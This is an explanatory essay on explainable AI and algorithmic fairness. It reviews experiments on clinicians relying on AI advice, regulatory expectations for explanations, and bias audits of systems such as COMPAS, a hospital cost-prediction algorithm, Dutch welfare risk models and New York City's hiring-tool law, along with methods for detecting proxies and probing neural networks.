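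Citations are another kind of explanation, one that doctors are used to checking. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology a language model that answered questions with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians answered each question alone, saw the model's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

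| Situation | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had good reason to give weight to the citations. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians saw support in a source, and on 65.8% of the others. But when they saw support for a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so the causation may be reversed, and physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been quicker to see support for it. The second row of the table is also based on only 48 decisions.

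Some encouraging results provide little evidence about this danger. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the software's advice was correct. This makes *p* equal to 1 in the formula for accuracy, so anything that makes people accept advice more often will look like an improvement.

### Adding up the studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles with 7,706 participants. People who received advice with an explanation performed 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received advice alone. In Bansal's beer-review task, where the standard deviation of unaided accuracy was nine percentage points, this would be a gain of less than one percentage point.

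Even that may be too high, because the gain was only 0.05 standard deviations, and could have been zero, in the studies with the fewest weaknesses in design and reporting, compared with 0.28 in those with the most. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. Advice with an explanation produced a gain of 0.52 standard deviations over no help, so most of the benefit comes from the advice.

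*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow the software when it was wrong.

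One possible reason for these poor results is that participants rarely find out whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI, comparing the combination with either the person or the software alone, whichever did better. Where participants saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. Where they received both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

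None of the studies randomly varied the feedback, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Bansal's participants learned the correct answer after each review, and they outperformed both the software and unaided people. But they did equally well when shown only a confidence figure, without an explanation, which suggests that feedback may help people use any signal about the software's reliability.

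Feedback on many important decisions also comes slowly. A radiologist may learn a biopsy result weeks later, and a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays.

### What refused applicants make of explanations

Experiments with affected people have mostly measured opinions. In *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked participants in three studies how just they found hypothetical automated decisions. The explanations took one of four forms: how much each input counted, which changes would have altered the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people in the same categories. The form mattered mainly when participants compared several. Those who saw only one judged the decision largely by what it was about. Refused borrowers normally receive one letter, so the form of explanation may matter less to their sense of justice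 than designers hope.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) presented 267 people with a loan decision. Explanations improved participants' view of how well the lender had informed them, and a chance to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. The study found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. Participants did not regard explanations and appeals as replacements for each other, which fits the law's practice of treating them as separate safeguards.

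In *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025) surveyed bank employees and the general public. They report that respondents wanted a right to reasons when refused credit, including the criteria and weights the bank used. The surveys did not test what people would do with the weights.

Perceived fairness is a poor target for a deployer because a pleasant but misleading letter could raise it. A more useful experiment would give people refusal letters along with their own records, plant an error in some of the records, and count who finds it and appeals. The invented lender could then learn whether applicants notice a stranger's missed payment more often when the letter includes the 60 points they lost for it. The experiment would also show how many people appeal when their records contain no error, which is what worries deployers. There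 is far less evidence on willingness to appeal than on perceived fairness.

### Laboratory tasks and working decisions

Controlled experiments have two advantages over observing real decisions. Researchers know the right answer, and they can give randomly chosen groups the same advice and vary only the explanation, so they can be fairly sure that the explanation caused any difference between the groups. A bank that studies its own refusals normally has neither advantage.

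Experiments cannot reproduce the conditions of the job. The typical study in Berger's collection consisted of a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Of the 45 medical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* points out that doctors normally also know the patient's history and other illnesses, and often choose among more than two treatments. Its participants did not know whether anyone had validated the software and may have assumed that it was free of errors.

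These gaps can distort the results in either direction. More information about the patient should make wrong advice easier to catch. But about half the predictions in Jabbour's trial came from biased models, and people who rarely see mistakes at work may be less alert than people in an experiment where mistakes are common. Clinicians under time pressure might also check less.

Clinicians over-rely on AI in some studies but not in others. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly kept to their own judgement. Jackson and colleagues cite hospital deployments in which clinicians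 rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first impression, so the software changed nothing for patients.

So a deployer cannot predict from a published experiment how its own staff will behave. It can run a trial with them, using past cases with known outcomes and including some in which the system's advice is wrong. Asking staff whether they trust the system is not enough, as the nurses' answers show.

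### What regulators ask for when failure injures people

In aviation, where researchers first described automation bias, regulators distinguish explanations by who reads them and when. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning systems that assist or work alongside people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. During a flight, the crew needs information that is understandable, relevant and well timed. A long list of feature attributions shown on final approach would not meet these needs, even if every attribution accurately reflected how the model worked.

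Certifiers, who decide whether a system may fly, have time for more detail on how it reaches its results. Accident investigators need recordings of what the system received, what it recommended and what the crew did. In November 2025 EASA turned this work into proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, its first regulatory proposal on the subject, and opened them to public comment.

In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British regulator MHRA jointly published non-binding transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices. The regulators want manufacturers to communicate what a device is for, how they developed it, how well it performs and, "when available", its logic. That qualifier leaves room for devices whose logic can't be explained. The information should reach both patients and clinicians at the point where they need it.

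FDA guidance also calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it, as the University of Michigan notes in its report on Jabbour's trial. The trial suggests that this review offers little protection against a biased model if the explanation is a heat map.

The EU's AI Act, a product-safety law that entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages, covers both hospitals and infrastructure. Its strictest duties for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, set out what developers and deployers of such systems must do:

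- The developer builds the system so that it keeps logs, and supplies enough information for the deployer to interpret the output.
- The developer designs it so that a person can oversee it effectively.
- The deployer assigns oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
- The deployer keeps the logs, and if it identifies a risk, it stops using the system and tells the developer and the authorities.

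Hummel and colleagues applied these duties to software that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, which helps coordinators to decide whom to move when beds run out. They found that the Act has much to say about the two organisations and little about the needs of the clinician at the screen. It sets no specific technical method for explanations either, so developers have to work out with clinicians what kind of information would be enough. (People affected by infrastructure systems do not get the Act's individual right to an explanation.)

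At a water company, operators need information to act on immediately, while logs are for investigating what happened afterwards. Suppose a model recommends cutting the chlorine dose at a treatment plant because a sensor has stuck at a high reading. The operator needs to know that the reading has not changed for an hour and how to switch to manual dosing. An engineer investigating the next day needs timestamped records of the sensor data, the model version, the recommendation and the operator's response. If the log contains only the recommendation, the engineer cannot tell whether the sensor, the model or the operator was at fault. CISA's voluntary guidance for such plants also recommends human oversight and a way to fail safely.

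### Testing, monitoring and the person on shift

London argued in 2019 that evidence of reliability can matter more than knowing how a medical system works. Nicolson and colleagues quote other researchers who recommend "rigorous internal and external validation of AI models" as a more direct way to achieve the goals of explanation. The experiments give this view considerable support. Heat maps did not help clinicians correct for the model that used age as a shortcut, but a hospital that compared the model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses for patients over 80 would have found the fault without relying on doctors to interpret images.

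A hospital that checks only the average performance of its software can miss the cases where the software offers no advantage. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated software that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done. The advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal values in several organ systems, which are the cases where doctors most want help.

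The same researchers then gave 228 intensive-care physicians six complex cases each. If the physicians had always followed a single recommended treatment, an expert panel would have judged 31.8% of their decisions optimal. The panel judged 56.3% optimal, because many physicians moved from a poor recommendation to a better treatment close to it. One physician wrote that it felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference from the aided group was not statistically significant.

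Without an explanation of the model, these physicians corrected bad advice by using their own assessment of the patient, which the recommendation had prompted them to reconsider. Physicians who instead saw a list of treatments to avoid did significantly worse, at 42.9%, and many complained that they would rather be told what to do.

Defenders of explanations reply that neither testing nor monitoring helps at the moment of failure. The argument is strongest for physical systems. Suppose a plant's model makes ten recommendations a day and normally gets one in 50 wrong, or about six a month. If a fault doubles the error rate, the company will see about 12 errors in the first month, which is barely enough to rule out bad luck. During that month the operators have to catch the extra errors themselves, one of which may be dangerous.

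This is a good reason to give operators more than a bare recommendation, but it doesn't show that they need an account of the model's reasoning. In the apartment experiment, a short note about the unusual layout removed most of the harm from information overload. A comparable note in a control room would warn operators that current conditions lie outside the training data, or that two sensors disagree. An attribution that assigns 40% of the model's output to a sensor does not show that the sensor is broken.

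Warnings and confidence figures can fail too. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which showing clinicians the software's certainty improved their diagnoses overall, but made them worse when the software was highly certain. A model's confidence may be highest where its training data is misleading, as with pneumonia in the over-80s. An operator therefore also needs a source of information independent of the model, such as a second gauge or a manual test of the water, and enough practice without the software to act on it.

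## Bias found in systems already in use, 2016 to 2025

A doctor who sees one patient at a time may never notice that a model makes the same mistake with every elderly patient. To find such a pattern, someone has to collect results for many people and learn which group each person belongs to and what happened to them afterwards. Journalists, academics and public authorities did this for several systems between 2016 and 2025. Their findings depended heavily on the information they could obtain.

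### Error rates in Broward County

In May 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the risk score in Eric Loomis's sentencing report, was biased against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, gave the reporters only the basics of the formula, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, so they studied the scores it produced. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the Broward County sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014.

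According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters next limited the analysis to people scored before trial, matched those people's names and birth dates with public criminal records, and checked who was arrested again within two years. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

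| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate: medium or high scores among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: low scores among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
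| Predictive value: new arrests among people with medium or high scores | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who were arrested again were more likely than black ones to have a low score. Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on predictive value, which is similar for both groups, so a judge can read a high score in much the same way for either group.

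Northpointe also criticised how ProPublica had handled the data. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that one of its main analyses included only people with two years of records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied the two-year cut-off only to people with no new arrest, so its data overstate how often defendants reoffend. The mistake distorts the predictive values but barely affects the two error rates, because one is calculated only among people who reoffended and the other only among those who did not.

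ProPublica also calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history. This finding is weaker because the analysis sorted ages into only three brackets. If the Black defendants within a bracket were younger on average, some of the effect of age would look like an effect of race. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which tries to infer parts of the COMPAS formula from public data, disputes some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains. It also suggests that staff may often have miscalculated scores, which the comparison of error rates could not reveal.

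### Why both standards cannot hold

Two hypothetical groups each have 100 defendants. The base rate, meaning the share who will be arrested again, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In each group, a risk tool gives high ratings to 60% of those who will be arrested again, and 60% of its high ratings are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 50 | 20 |
| High rating, new arrest | 30 | 12 |
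| High rating, no new arrest | 20 | 8 |
| Predictive value | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

The tool meets Northpointe's standard perfectly, yet a person in group A who will not be arrested again is four times as likely to get a high rating as such a person in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is unavoidable, because the four quantities are tied together:

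false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here *p* is the base rate and PPV is the predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Someone could equalise the error rates in the example by giving high ratings to another 24 people in group B who will not be arrested again. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 40%. But only 12 of the 44 high ratings in group B (27%) would be correct, so judges would have good reason to take a high rating less seriously for a defendant from group B.

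Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required that a score of 70% mean a 70% risk in both groups, and that the average score be the same in both groups among people who reoffend and among people who don't. A score can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. It can come close only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The proof also applies to a judge who estimates risks without software.

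The proofs weaken ProPublica's case, since unequal error rates do not show that Northpointe built its score badly, but they don't show that using the score is fair. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives a longer penalty to anyone with a high rating. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high rating adds 12 months, those in group A serve 12 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 3.6 months more on average than those in group B. If a high rating brings help instead, such as support on release, group A gets more of it. Courts, not statisticians, must therefore choose a standard based on how they use the score.

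Both sides also used arrests to measure crime. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the base rates are biased, and a score can satisfy Northpointe's standard by accurately predicting the biased arrests.

### Health costs in place of health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much damage software can do when it predicts a poorly chosen outcome. The study examined software that many health systems use to select patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. It used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large American academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration.

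The software did not use race as an input, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the gap because they had the software's inputs, its scores, data on the patients' later health and, most importantly, the outcome the developer had trained it to predict, which was the cost of care. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have missed the bias.

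To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models on the same hospital's data that differed only in the outcome they predicted.

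| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The model identified more of the sick patients but fewer of the expensive ones, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money.

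The developer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected far less of the problem, as Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked people at random within each band of scores.

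### Dutch benefit checks

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit and choose which ones its staff should check. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff did not learn why the model had picked an application. The authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small mistakes such as a missing signature, and demanded that they repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

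In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority, which could demand internal documents and question officials, concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality in the childcare benefits affair was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee described the affair as an "unprecedented injustice" that December, and the government resigned a month later. The data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in 2021.

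Removing nationality from the model would have spared some families a check, but it would not have prevented the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, because the model only selected files for review. Officials chose to demand full repayment for minor errors, which ruined people, and the highest administrative court upheld that practice until 2019. Examining the software alone would not have revealed the repayment rule.

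Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model with 315 inputs to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year by their risk of breaking the rules. Some inputs recorded a caseworker's impressions, including comments on a person's appearance. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the model through freedom-of-information requests. The city also accidentally released the training data, which covered 12,707 people. In 2023, the newsroom and the magazine *WIRED* rebuilt the system and changed one characteristic of an invented person at a time. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the risk score.

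This experiment measured how each characteristic affected the model's score, which no refusal letter or table of outcomes could have shown. It could not establish how many innocent people investigators had visited because of the score. The training data also covered only people the city had already investigated, so it contained no information about fraud among anyone else.

Amsterdam tried to avoid bias in its Smart Check model, which scored new welfare applications on 15 characteristics and left out nationality and sex. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves a reader can inspect, and trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In tests, the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers changed how much each past case counted in training, and the difference largely disappeared.

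The city ran a pilot on live applications in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation. Amsterdam abandoned it that November and left the job to caseworkers alone, who may also be biased. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published the story in 2025, after the city gave them extensive access. Amsterdam had consulted experts and welfare recipients, used a readable model and tested it for bias, but only the pilot showed that a correction fitted to old cases did not work for new applicants.

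### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | Example | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome records | COMPAS | Different error rates between groups | The input or weight responsible, and bias in the recorded outcome |
| Documents | Childcare benefits | Unlawful inputs, harsh rules, warnings that managers ignored | How much an input changed the scores, and proxies that nobody wrote down |
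| Code | Arkansas home care, Rotterdam | Programming errors, the list of inputs, the outcome a model predicts | The weights of a trained model, which are usually in a separate file |
| The model itself | Rotterdam | How the score changes when one input changes | Who receives scores in practice, whether flagged people did anything wrong, what staff did next |

The kind of access outsiders need to investigate bias depends on the system. With a working model of the hospital software but no health records, they could have tried thousands of invented patients without finding the bias, because the software had no input for race and gave sensible predictions of cost. Documents stating that it predicted cost would have given them a better clue, and health records would have confirmed the bias. In the case of COMPAS, ProPublica had good outcome records but would have needed the model to tell whether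 the questions about education and jobs contributed to the difference between the groups.

Outsiders can seldom choose which systems they audit. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which examines a system at the Dutch agency DUO, notes that auditors often face restricted access to data and uncertainty about which measure of fairness to use. ProPublica got access through Florida's records law, Obermeyer's team through a cooperative hospital, and the Rotterdam journalists through a mistake by the city. A law that requires audits could make access less dependent on luck.

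### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have certain hiring and promotion software audited every year by someone independent. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers may not use such a tool without an audit and the required notices. They must publish the results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The central figure is the impact ratio:

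impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

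For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Most of the employers recruit Cornell University students, so other parts of the job market may differ.

These figures do not show that most employers broke the law or that most hiring software is fair. The rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its tool meets this test, so two companies using the same product can have different obligations to applicants. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

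The published ratios may also be better than the unpublished ones. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit but not published it. These clients face a fine of up to $1,500 a day, but publishing a bad ratio could lead to a far more expensive discrimination lawsuit. The published reports also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups involved made up less than 2% of the data, and most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups.

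Even a complete report would contain only selection rates, which don't show whether the rejected candidates could have done the job or which input put them at a disadvantage. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Employers usually rent the software, so they and their auditors often cannot examine the model or its training data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing firm, also report problems with the impact ratio and the reliability of the data.

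In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's auditors called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had received two complaints in two years, and most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Its staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

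The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told the law firm's clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. For hiring software, the department's investigators would still have to establish how much weight each employer gives a score before they could tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

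## Looking for bias inside the model, 2018 to 2026

The ratios that New York employers publish can show that a hiring tool passes fewer women than men, but not which part of the tool causes the difference. To find that out, an auditor has to run the model on chosen inputs or examine its workings. This is easiest with tabular models, because their inputs have names.

### A postcode that stands for a group

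Suppose the invented lender starts deducting 60 points from applicants who live in certain postcodes. In group B, 70% of applicants live there, compared with 20% in group A. The average deduction is 0.7 × 60 = 42 points for group B and 0.2 × 60 = 12 points for group A. Group B loses 30 more points on average, even though group is not an input.

An auditor can identify the postcode's effect using feature attribution. If the groups are equally large, the average deduction across all applicants is 27 points. SHAP, which divides the difference between a person's score and the average score among the inputs, gives the postcode a share of −33 points for people in the listed areas and +27 for everyone else. These shares depend on where a person lives and not on their group, so the auditor sees the difference between groups only after averaging the shares by group.

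| | Living in the listed postcodes | Average deduction | Average SHAP value of the postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 12 points | +15 |
| Group B | 70% | 42 points | −15 |

*FairLint-DL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a neural network trained on Adult, a standard dataset of census records. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but one racial group received favourable predictions at 56% of the other's rate, apparently because other inputs carried much of the same information as race.

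Averages over all applicants can also hide bias. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes research on American mortgage applications in which race seemed to matter little overall but a great deal among large loans. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation for different kinds of loan.

Sharma (2026) explains in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that American lenders usually lack data on race and have to estimate it, commonly from surnames and addresses. If the estimate puts 20% of each group in the wrong one, the apparent deductions become 36 points for group B and 18 for group A, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to where people live. An estimate that relies on addresses could instead exaggerate the gap, because it would tend to put anyone from the listed postcodes in group B.

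### Testing inputs for proxies

A model may have thousands of inputs, too many for someone to review by intuition. Sharma, who works for the American lender Upstart but writes in a personal capacity, proposes an automatic test. For each value or range of values of an input, the lender calculates what share of the people with that value belong to a given group, and flags the input if any share is too high.

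At the invented lender, 78% of applicants from the listed postcodes belong to group B if the groups are equally large. If group B makes up only a tenth of applicants, the share falls to 28%, although the postcodes are just as strong a clue. A fixed threshold of 50% would miss them. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the clue, *K*, and calculates the threshold from it:

K = (share of group B in the listed postcodes) / (share of everyone else there) = 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5

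threshold = Kπ / (1 − π + Kπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. With *K* = 3.5, the threshold is 78% for a group that makes up half of the applicants and 28% for one that makes up a tenth. The lender chooses *K*, and Sharma suggests basing the choice on inputs that reviewers have already accepted. Credit scores, for example, differ between groups, but lenders and regulators accept them. This is practical, but the test will be too lenient if the lender has been lax about which inputs it accepts.

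The test covers what an input reveals about a group and leaves out how much the model relies on it. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, measure both. For any part *P* of a linear score, and group membership *Z*, they calculate

association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z))

influence = Var(P) / Var(score)

Association is the squared correlation between *P* and the group, and influence is the variance of *P* divided by the variance of the whole score. For the postcode deduction, the association is 0.25 if the groups are the same size. If scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, the influence is 891 / 10,000, or about 0.09. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, so the deduction counts as a proxy. If the lender deducted one point instead of 60, the association would stay the same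 but the influence would be close to zero.

Checking one input at a time can miss proxies that several inputs form together. Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, none of which directly measured race. The strongest single input had an association with race of 0.73, but a weighted combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85. Even when any one input was exempted from the search, related inputs still formed proxies that were nearly as strong.

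Lenders typically delete an input when they find it is a proxy, which makes the model less accurate. Sharma suggests altering the input instead. Length of credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age. If a lender counts at most 15 years of it, the model can still distinguish new borrowers from experienced ones but can no longer separate 45-year-olds from 70-year-olds. Sharma's program learns such corrections from the other inputs.

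### Whether the lender may use it

A gap of 30 points is not enough to decide whether the deduction is wrong. The deduction serves a purpose only if people in the listed postcodes default more often than people elsewhere with the same income, time in the job and missed payments. The lender would have to show this first, and somebody would still have to decide whether a person should lose points for their neighbours' defaults.

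Attributions cannot show whether a model predicts well. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* (Damen, Wiersma and colleagues) demonstrates LIME and SHAP for internal auditors on a model of German loans. For one applicant, LIME gave low age as a main reason for a bad rating, which should prompt an auditor to ask about age discrimination. But the model classified only 148 of the 200 test loans correctly, and a lender that approved everyone would have been right on 165. Accuracy is not the only measure of a credit model, since a default costs more than a lost customer, but an auditor would need the test results as well as the explanation to question the model's performance.

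An influential input does not prove discrimination either. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) examines credit models that met three standard measures of fairness between men and women. In a SHAP analysis, marital status was the most influential demographic input, and the paper treats it as a proxy for gender. That is a good reason to investigate, but to show harm, an auditor would also need evidence that using marital status gave women worse scores than men who were equally likely to repay.

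Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one input as justified and then search for the remaining proxies. They tried this on a Chicago police list that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Without access to the police model, they built a substitute that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. Once they exempted gang membership, no remaining proxy had an association with race above 0.033. This shows that most of the link with race came from gang membership, but the calculation does not test whether gang membership is an acceptable factor or whether the police recorded it correctly.

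*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) makes the same kind of judgement explicit. Its method compares people from different groups who have equal "aptitude", the quality that matters for the decision, such as the ability to repay. Someone has to supply the background knowledge used to define aptitude and match people across groups.

The answer also depends on the law. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that direct discrimination in EU law does not require bad intent and can cover a proxy that is "inseparably linked" to a protected characteristic. Most proxies fall under indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. A deployer can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. If the two groups were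 ethnic groups, a European lender would have to justify the postcode deduction. Since July 2026, an American lender has faced a claim under Regulation B only if it intended the postcodes to stand for a group.

### What a neural network encodes and what it uses

A neural network that reads a whole job application turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer until it produces an answer. It has no input labelled "postcode" or "sex", so researchers look for information about protected groups in the activations.

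One way to look for bias inside a model is to compute a concept vector. The researcher runs the network on many texts about women and many about men, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction along which the groups differ. Another way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a person's group from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the group.

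A network can encode information without using it for the decision. A language model, for example, has to represent a person's gender to write "she" or "he" correctly in the next sentence. Researchers can test whether a decision depends on gender by changing the activations along the direction that encodes it and checking whether the output changes.

Two tiny credit models with two activations each, *h₁* and *h₂*, show the difference.

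| | Average activations (h₁, h₂) | Model 1: 300 + 100h₁ | Model 2: 300 + 100h₁ − 10h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | (2, 1) | 500 | 490 |
| Group B | (2, 5) | 500 | 450 |
| Either group, after setting h₂ to 3 | (2, 3) | 500 | 470 |

A probe that predicts "group B" whenever *h₂* is above 3 works equally well on both models, so an auditor who relied on it would suspect both. The intervention removes a 40-point gap in model 2 but changes nothing in model 1, so only model 2 uses the information.

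Real networks have thousands of activations in each layer, and the group direction usually runs across many of them. The general form of the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

where *v* is the list of activations, *u* is the concept vector scaled to length one, v·u measures how far *v* lies along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Researchers sometimes set the position to zero instead. In the example, zero lies outside the range between the groups' averages, and pushing activations to unfamiliar values can damage a network.

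Interventions give better evidence than probes, but they can also mislead. If *h₂* carried information about savings as well as about the group, the edit would remove both, and an auditor could not tell which information had lowered the scores. Even after linear erasure makes a group undetectable to simple probes, the network may still encode it in a more complicated form.

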